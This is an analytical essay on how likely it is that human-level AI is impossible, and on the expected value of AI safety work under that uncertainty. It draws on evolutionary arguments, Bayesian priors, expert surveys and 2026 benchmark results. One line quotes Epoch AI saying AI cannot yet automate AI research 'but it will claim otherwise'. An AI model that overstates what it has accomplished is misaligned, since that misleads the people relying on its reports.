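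Even if the brain is as efficient as such a circuit can be, AI does not have to match its efficiency. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need 12 kW. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost £2.40 an hour, well below a skilled worker's wage.

The cost of a given level of performance has also been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

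They estimate that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing, so cheaper chips cannot explain most of it. Some of the rest probably comes from programs that reach the same result with less computation. If so, a given ability does not require a fixed amount of computation, and Stiefel and Coggan's assumption fails for at least the abilities these tests measure.

But the price trend covers only abilities that machines already have, and developing new ones is getting more expensive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Prices may also be falling partly because investors are willing to cover AI companies' losses, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out.

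It is also uncertain how fast AI prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted for quality in a different way and found that prices only about halved each year. Zhu also found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text to reach an answer. So a 13-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score does not mean that a day's work by an AI becomes 13 times cheaper.

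High running costs might limit the number of AIs without preventing AI altogether. The forum post *Counting AGIs* suggests that if human-level machines were very expensive to run, the world would barely change at first, whereas 100 million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like doubling the American workforce. Safety work would therefore still have a point if AI were expensive, and people would have more time to do it.

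### Evolution's luck

Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to find, which our existence does not show. Even if only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of a planet that did would find that evolution had produced them, just as we do.

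Philosophers have not settled what people should conclude from the fact that they exist, and the answer affects how much this observation selection effect weakens Chalmers's inference. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main views with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

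Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent are if it lands tails, so if you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with more people in your position. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the effect of your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

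On the Self-Indication Assumption, we should be almost certain that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, because otherwise there would be far fewer observers like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, this consideration alone favours easier evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh any biological evidence to the contrary. They recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can learn nothing either way from our own existence, because every civilisation finds that it evolved, so we need other evidence.

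The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed without any of this, so it is evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck.

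Human intelligence may have been hard to evolve. Shulman's slides, published by MIRI, leave open the possibility that the step from a crow's intelligence to ours was very hard, or that our wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

The timing of evolution is also informative. A step is "hard" if it would typically take longer than the total time T for which a planet can support life. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ.

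Intelligence appeared on Earth about four-fifths of the way through the planet's habitable period. If intelligence takes seven hard steps to evolve, it would appear that early on 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the planets where it evolves at all. With 20 steps the share is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. So evolution probably did not depend on a long series of lucky accidents. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

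But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter took the timing of our evolution as evidence that intelligence is rare. If it typically evolved much faster than it did here, we should have expected to appear earlier, and a typical time close to the Earth's habitable period would be a coincidence. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer than that period.

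For AI, it matters which steps in the evolution of intelligence required luck. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore them, because computers do not need cells. Only luck in the evolution of brains would mean that AI is harder to build.

Even if no such luck was needed, nobody could build AI by simply rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of neural activity in one year would take about 10³⁷ FLOPS with the simple neuron model, and the full range of their estimates is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The supercomputer Frontier reaches about 10¹⁸. Shulman and Bostrom expect that better methods could greatly reduce the computation needed, but cannot say whether by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

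The inference from evolution matters less in 2026 than it did in 2012, because people have built machines that do much of what once required a human mind. Observation selection does not explain those machines away, since we could have existed without them, but it might still hide some of the difficulty of producing the abilities they lack.

### The limits of human designers

People may be unable to understand anything as complex as their own brains. Chalmers answered that they could copy a brain first and learn from experiments on the copy. In the LessWrong thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, one participant doubted that this would help, because evolution is "really good at obfuscation". Another replied that biologists have learned a good deal about muscles, the immune system and honeybee communication, even though none of these evolved to be understood.

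People may not need to fully understand an AI to build one. Farmers bred better crops without knowing about genes, and engineers can similarly search for a design that works even if nobody understands it, as long as they can generate candidates and test whether they are good.

The computer scientist Mark Humphrys observed in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen* (1997) that most people know how to walk but could not explain how they do it. A robot can also learn to walk by moving about and adjusting its internal values until they work, without its makers having to write down the rules. Engineers train language models by adjusting a very large number of such values, without first working out a full theory of language.

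A critic can still say that someone has to choose the right learning method, and that this choice may be too difficult for us. Machines might help us choose, but they cannot yet do it alone. Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Safety work is harder if people can build AI without understanding it. Those who build it by copying, search or learning may have a very capable machine long before they can tell what goals it has, whereas if building AI required understanding it, they would at least know what they had made.

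### Whether people will finish the job

Humphrys accepted in his talk that a machine could have a mind, but argued that AI would fail for a mundane reason. He thought human intelligence depends on growing up among others of one's kind, so machines would need a society and culture of their own. That would mean building millions of them and giving them room to live, and "the planet is already full". He expected researchers to work their way up from artificial insects to dogs, then fail somewhere around *Homo erectus*.

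The robots of the day supported his pessimism. He described a robot football match in which the loser scored all five goals, three of them own goals. He recalled feeling sorry for Cog, a robot torso at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alone in a dark laboratory on a Sunday afternoon. He expected the field to need another one or two hundred years and concluded that "we won't see full AI in our lives".

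Humphrys was right that culture matters, but machines did not have to develop their own, because language models learned from the enormous written record of human culture. Machines also don't need living space, since many copies of a program can run on the same computers. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the computers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Machines learned to write essays before they could reliably tidy a room, whereas Humphrys expected language to come fairly easily once a machine could find its way around the world like an animal.

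His forecast about full AI has not quite failed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to *Our latest work*, its list of publications. But the models fall short for reasons other than the obstacle he identified.

Progress could also stop for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that existing trends could continue until 2030, and named regulation, a loss of investor confidence, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the recent pace of progress to resources that already existed, such as factories making graphics chips for video games and large amounts of digital text. The world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and some of those early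 advantages will eventually run out.

Growth in spending will also have to slow, perhaps quite soon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. Four more years at that rate would take it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the American economy.

A slowdown would delay AI, but putting it out of reach would require a halt that began before anyone built a dangerous machine and lasted indefinitely. There is little sign of such a halt in 2026. Companies are racing each other, and even if investors lost interest, the existing chips and published methods would remain available for another attempt. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that a collapse of civilisation might stop the work permanently, but this would happen only if nobody ever recovered enough to resume it.

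## How probable it is that AI is impossible

None of these arguments proves that people will never build AI, but an argument can make its conclusion likely without proving it. The objection to safety work depends on strong evidence that AI is impossible, and critics sometimes offer evidence only that it is difficult.

### What evidence of impossibility looks like

A long run of failures does not by itself show that a task is impossible. For centuries mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem. They also failed to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a fact about π that implies nobody can square the circle. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem.

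Physicists know that perpetual motion is impossible, much as Lindemann knew that squaring the circle is, because they have confirmed the conservation of energy in many experiments that had nothing to do with perpetual motion machines. If their only evidence were that every such machine so far had stopped, the next one might be the exception. Nobody has found a comparable law that rules out machine intelligence.

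Somebody may still find a barrier to AI. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks from people who answered a survey about the future of AI, includes a comparison with David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which was much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had published his theorem. The respondent does not think the theorem is a barrier to AI, but uses it as an example of how a barrier can appear unexpectedly when people come to understand a problem better. This is a good reason not to put the probability that AI is impossible at zero, though it applies to almost any unfinished project.

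A bad argument that AI is possible is not evidence that it is impossible. If Chalmers's argument from brain emulation fails, the probability that AI is possible returns to what it would have been without that argument. It would fall further only if people had good reason to expect that someone would have found a sound argument by now.

Experts who call something impossible have a mixed record. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who said in a September 1933 speech that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2016 comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan that Enrico Fermi, two years before he oversaw the first reactor, said nuclear power was 50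 years from producing more energy than it used.

Rutherford held his view because physicists were splitting atoms by firing particles at them, and so few of the particles hit anything that the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but Szilard thought of another. Many doubts about AI have the same weakness, because they rest on the failings of current methods.

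Famous cases of experts wrongly calling something impossible are weak evidence of how often such claims are false, because people rarely retell the cases in which the experts were right. Few people remember the chemists who said that a particular furnace would not turn lead into gold. Optimists about AI have also made bad predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

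### What 70 years without success show

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing a machine that most people accept as a match for human intelligence. Suppose that someone in 1956 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI was impossible. If it was impossible, 70 years of failure were certain. If it was possible, they had some lower probability, F. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that AI is impossible is now

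0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × F)

The answer depends on F, which depends on how soon this person expected AI to arrive if it was possible. Suppose the chance of success was the same each year, and the person treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Then F is 1/71, and the probability of impossibility rises from 10 per cent to about 89 per cent.

This apparently strong evidence against AI comes from a strange assumption. If every yearly chance of success was equally likely, the average was 50 per cent, so this person expected even odds of success within a year of the Dartmouth workshop. The result also depends on the unit of time. If the person made the same assumption about monthly chances, the same history would contain 840 failures, and the probability that AI is impossible would be about 99 per cent.

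Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, avoids this by choosing the chance of success in the first year directly. He considered how often people achieve comparable goals, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settled on a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1/(b + 1), then in his simplest model the probability of n failures in a row is

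F = b / (b + n)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, or a Beta(1, 299) prior, F is 299/369, or about 81 per cent. The probability of impossibility rises only from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. This prior gives a probability of one half that AI would take about 300 years or more, so 70 years without it are not very surprising. Counting in months makes no difference, as long as the chance for the first month is correspondingly smaller.

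Davidson did a similar calculation for someone who began with a 20 per cent probability that AI was impossible and had seen no success by 2020.

| Chance of success in the first year | Probability of impossibility by 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

The more optimistic people were at the start, the more the failures should make them doubt that AI is possible. Davidson thinks the last two results are implausible, and takes this as a strong reason to reject first-year chances above 1 in 20. This reasoning is slightly circular if the aim is to estimate how likely AI is to be impossible, but his comparison with other technologies gives him a separate reason to prefer lower first-year chances.

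Early optimists could also explain the failures by supposing that AI was possible but would take longer than they had hoped. Suppose someone gave a 10 per cent probability to AI being impossible and split the rest equally between first-year chances of success of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. After 70 years without AI, most of the weight on the 1-in-10 view has moved, mainly to the slower ones, and the probability that AI is impossible has risen to about 17 per cent.

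With a prior like Davidson's, past failures to build AI barely change the probability that it is impossible, which depends mainly on the probability one starts with. At a first-year chance of success of 1 in 300, an initial 1 per cent rises to 1.2 per cent and an initial 50 per cent rises to 55 per cent. Davidson's central estimate starts at 10 per cent, a figure he admits he chose by intuition.

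One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability, and called the approach "useless". Davidson argues that research need not literally be a series of trials, because one can treat the model as a set of beliefs about how much effort AI will take. This answers the complaint about trials, but someone still has to choose the first-year chance, a choice Davidson calls highly subjective.

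The model also cannot distinguish impossibility from a very long wait. With a 10 per cent initial probability of impossibility and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the model now gives about a 36 per cent chance that nobody will build AI in the next thousand years, and impossibility accounts for only a third of that. But the model treats a year of research in 1960 as equal to a year in 2026, when far more people and computers are at work. When Davidson counted researchers or computing power instead of years, his estimates of the chance of AI by 2036 were two to four times as high.

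A more serious limitation is that the model ignores partial success. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had finished. That person could not tell a field that had achieved nothing from one that was nearly done. Davidson intended his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and there is now a great deal of it.

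### How far to trust a proof

A proof that AI is impossible would be much better evidence than a record of failure, but it would still not justify certainty. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why, using the fear that physics experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, might destroy the Earth. Safety reports had put the probability of some of these disasters at a few in a billion or less, but such a figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound.

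If X is the event in question and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X | ¬A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. In one of their examples, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

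Ord and colleagues point out that reports quite often call an event impossible. Such a claim means only that P(X | A) is zero, so P(X) can still be well above zero.

The same formula applies if X is the event that people build AI. Suppose a proof leaves AI a one-in-a-million chance, there is a 5 per cent probability that the proof is flawed, and AI has a 50 per cent chance if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025

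So the chance of AI is about 2.5 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the proof is flawed. Strengthening the proof's conclusion from "one in a million" to "impossible" would barely change that figure. Whether 2.5 per cent is enough to justify safety work depends on how much the work costs and how much harm AI could do.

Five per cent is a modest estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Another study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers aren't bad enough to retract. A short mathematical proof that many experts have checked should be less likely to contain a flaw,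 at least in its mathematics.

But an argument about the world can also go wrong outside its calculations. Ord and colleagues divide the probability that an argument is sound into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Here T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model applies the theory adequately to the case, and C that the calculations are correct. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, a then unknown source of heat within the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got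 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The distinction is useful for assessing arguments that AI is impossible, because their weakest part is usually the model. Lucas and Penrose rely on Gödel's theorem, which nobody doubts, but their argument also requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Van Rooij and colleagues may have calculated correctly, but Guerzhoy denies that their formal problem represents human behaviour. Checking the steps of a proof by computer can bring P(C) very close to 1, but it cannot show whether the symbols describe people correctly.

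A 95 per cent chance of being sound is therefore far too high for the arguments that critics have actually produced. If such an argument has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and AI has a 50 per cent chance if the argument is unsound, then AI's overall chance is 47.5 per cent. The argument lowers the probability by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result depends almost entirely on how likely AI would be without it.

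Several independent arguments would strengthen the case that AI is impossible. If there were two independent proofs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed would be 0.25 per cent, and the probability of AI in the example would drop to about 0.13 per cent. The existing arguments do not reinforce each other like this. Penrose says that human thinking is not computable, while van Rooij and colleagues assume that it is, so at most one of them can be right.

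The formula also applies to arguments that AI must be possible. If Deutsch's argument from physics has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and AI has a 50 per cent chance of being possible if it is not, the probability that AI is possible is 97.5 per cent. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning could be wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that people should take a proof at face value, the chance of AI in the first example would still be about 0.25 per cent, which is 2,500 times the probability the proof gives.

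### What experts say

Few surveys ask experts directly how likely it is that AI is impossible. Most ask when AI will arrive, and some offer "never" as an answer. How many experts choose "never" depends a good deal on the question's wording.

At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, 50 of 123 participants (41 per cent) said that machines would never be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this result and others from the same day. Only 21 per cent of 89 people said that we would never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 14 per cent of 110 said the same of the brain's architecture. Some of those who answered "never" to the first question may have been thinking of consciousness or emotion, since "every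 other aspect" is a very demanding standard.

Müller and Bostrom's own survey in 2012 and 2013 set a lower standard. It covered machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and give the years by which the probability of such machines would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or tick "never" for any of the three.

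Two people (1.2 per cent) ticked "never" for the 10 per cent mark, seven (4.1 per cent) for the 50 per cent mark and 28 (16.5 per cent) for the 90 per cent mark. The 28 may include people who thought AI likely, since somebody who was 85 per cent confident that people would eventually build such machines should also have ticked "never" for the 90 per cent mark. Only the two people who ticked it for the 10 per cent mark clearly thought AI very unlikely ever to exist.

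Answers to another question make this result less clear. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, 17.8 per cent of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about 30 people, far more than the two who thought the probability would never reach even 10 per cent. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, but the survey does not show whether they did.

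The sample was also unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers. People who choose to work on general intelligence presumably think it can be built. But the survey also included 43 people from a philosophy conference that Müller and Bostrom describe as often critical of claims about easy progress.

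The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has questioned researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round and defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a round conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

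In 2016 the respondents as a group gave even odds of such machines by 2061. By the latest round that date had moved to 2042, but the date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 56-year gap suggests that respondents do not have settled probabilities for a survey to record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may include too many optimists, and people who think AI is impossible seldom choose to work on it.

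The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a better guide to impossibility. It reports the answers a panel gave in April and May 2026. The Institute set a high standard for AGI, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

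If AGI is impossible, the panel should not agree that it exists, so the median expert's probability of impossibility is presumably at most 20 per cent. It is probably lower, because the 20 per cent also includes the chances that AGI arrives after 2100, that the panel refuses to recognise it, and that a disaster stops the research.

The newest survey asked about impossibility more directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from Romania, reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Four respondents (3.9 per cent) said that nobody could achieve AGI, while 22.3 per cent said that it already existed. With so few respondents,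 the true share of sceptics among similar researchers could easily be 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

The share of people who say "never" is also not the probability that they are right, because the other 99 researchers may each have had some doubt and the four sceptics may not have been certain.

Many researchers who expect AI do not expect it from current methods. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports similar doubts in a 2025 survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These doubts, like Rutherford's, are about a method, so someone can hold them and still think AI possible or even likely.

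### The record of 2026

Experts have recently tended to expect too little of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records that in 2025 a quarter of one expert panel gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, notes that an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, appeared in September 2026.

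The experts also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Results from newer models soon suggested that these forecasts were much too low. In the spring of 2026, the same panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

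AI also improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out how to succeed in new, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

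AI models did worse in Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, where none met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when Epoch AI's staff graded the model's work by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

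*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar weakness. AI agents received two research questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Twelve of the study's coauthors had predicted the outcome beforehand. Seven put the chance of full success at 30 per cent or less. Seven expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one expected the agents to fail at carrying out the work.

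Successes and failures do not count equally as evidence about whether AGI is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century. If that is right, the models of 2026 should still fall short of a good employee, just as they should if AGI is impossible. Epoch AI's result is therefore about equally likely either way. It also largely repeats the evidence from 70 years without success, so it would be a mistake to count it again.

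The successes are more informative, because an obstacle to machine intelligence could have stopped machines well before they solved famous problems in mathematics. If these successes were five times as likely when AI is possible as when it is impossible, they would reduce a 12 per cent probability of impossibility to about 3 per cent. If they were only twice as likely, they would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

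Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the successes were no more likely if AI is feasible than if it is impossible, because proofs and puzzle games have fixed rules and the obstacle they describe lies elsewhere. Even the Navier–Stokes result fits their view, since the prize problem is about whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions, and solving it does not enable anyone to predict a turbulent stream. They also argue that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. The results of 2026 do not refute their claim, but it now has to allow for machines that can do much of what scientists and engineers do.

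Other claims of impossibility are no longer tenable, such as the claims that a digital computer cannot discover important new mathematics and that programs can solve only the kinds of puzzle they have already seen. Penrose's strict claim about Gödel sentences remains, but it is now much harder to argue that this limit would keep machines from doing the mathematics people care about. The results are not evidence about whether machines can be conscious, and they do not prove that a machine could outdo people at everything.

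The probability that matters for safety work, q, is the probability that the relevant kind of AI is impossible or will stay infeasible. If the relevant kind is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, at a reasonable cost, the evidence suggests that q is somewhere between 3 and 20 per cent. Neither figure is a firm limit, because the lower one relies on a guess about how much the successes of 2026 show, and the upper one on the median estimate from an expert panel that may lean towards optimism.

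The value of q should be lower for machines able to do great harm, since they would need far fewer abilities. A critic who was 95 per cent sure that some proof ruled out even these machines, and who otherwise gave them an even chance of being possible, would put q at about 97.5 per cent. No argument against AI so far comes close to justifying that much confidence.

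## The expected value of friendly AI work if AI may be impossible

If q, the probability that the relevant kind of AI is impossible or will stay infeasible, is between 3 and 20 per cent, there will probably be an AI for safety work to make safe. But whether the work is worth doing also depends on how much good it would do if AI arrived. So a low q doesn't show that the work is worthwhile, and a critic's estimate of 90 per cent doesn't show that it is a waste.

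### The formula

Suppose first that AI is certainly possible, and that a piece of safety work would lower the probability of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. The reduction, d, is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. If L is the loss from a catastrophe, the work is worth d × L on average, just as lowering the chance of losing $1 billion by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million.

If AI may be impossible, people get this benefit only with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is (1 − q) × d × L. If AI does turn out to be impossible, the work may still be worth something for other reasons. Call that amount s. It adds q × s to the total. The cost, c, comes off in either case. It includes the best other use of the same money and people, which may be worth much more than the sum on the invoice. So

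value = (1 − q) × d × L + q × s − c

Evidence that AI is impossible raises q, which shrinks the first term in proportion to 1 − q. Half of the term is left when q is 50 per cent, a tenth when it is 90 per cent, and a hundredth when it is 99 per cent. The term reaches zero only when q is 100 per cent, but the total can turn negative well before that because the cost does not shrink.

The break-even probability is the chance of AI being feasible that makes the total zero. If s is zero, it is c / (d × L). Regulators make a similar calculation when they cannot estimate what a rule would achieve. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes agencies asking how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. For safety work, the question is how likely AI would have to be to justify the work.

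### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $1 million. L is then $8 quadrillion, or $8 × 10¹⁵. The work's cost, c, is $100 million. The work would be useless if AI were impossible, so s is zero.

If d is one in a million, a feasible AI would make the work worth $8 billion. The work costs $100 million, so it breaks even when the probability of AI is 1.25 per cent ($100 million divided by $8 billion). The hypothetical proof of impossibility, with its 5 per cent chance of a flaw, left a 2.5 per cent chance of AI. At that probability, the expected benefit is $200 million, twice the cost.

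If d is one in ten million, the break-even probability is 12.5 per cent, and the same 2.5 per cent chance is too small because the expected benefit is only $20 million. If d is one in a billion, the work is worth at most $8 million, which is less than it costs even if AI is certain.

| d | Break-even probability | Net value if AI has a 2.5% chance | Net value if AI has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
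| 1 in a million | 1.25% | $100 million | $6.3 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 12.5% | −$80 million | $540 million |
| 1 in a billion | None | −$99.8 million | −$93.6 million |

If d is one in ten million, the objection to safety work succeeds for someone who gives AI a 2.5 per cent chance but fails for someone who gives it 80 per cent. If d is one in a billion, the work is poor value for both of them, and the possibility that AI is impossible has almost no bearing on that result.

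So d can matter as much as q, and often more. If q is between 3 and 20 per cent, going from one end of that range to the other changes the first term of the formula by less than a fifth, whereas lowering d from one in a million to one in ten million cuts that term by nine-tenths. People who accept that range for q therefore have much more to gain from arguing about d than about q.

Some philosophers object to multiplying such small probabilities by such large losses. But anyone who uses this method has to accept that the result sometimes supports the critic's view.

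### Where the figures could come from

A value of $1 million per life is fairly low by official standards. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American government agencies routinely use $10 million or more. Using $10 million for everyone would divide the break-even probabilities by ten, but the work with a d of one in a billion would still lose money, because it would be worth at most $80 million.

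The figure of one in a million for d matches an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in the coming century at 0.1 per cent or more, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Multiplied together, these figures imply that $1 billion would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 and, in proportion, $100 million would reduce it by one in a million.

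They admit that nobody has hard quantitative evidence for figures like these. Their 0.1 per cent already allows for the chance that AI never comes, so multiplying it by 1 − q would count that chance twice. Someone who accepts their figure and puts q at 20 per cent should first divide it by 0.8, which makes d 1.25 in a million.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such estimates as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". It points out that governments have to set priorities, and do not worry much about alien invasions. A break-even figure partly answers this objection, because it can be used without knowing the exact value of d. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible, the work in the example is worthwhile as long as d is above one in 64 million. If the chance is 2.5 per cent, d must be above one in 2 million. Someone still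 has to judge whether d is above the break-even figure, and for much theoretical work on friendly AI that judgement is close to a guess.

#### The best other use of the money

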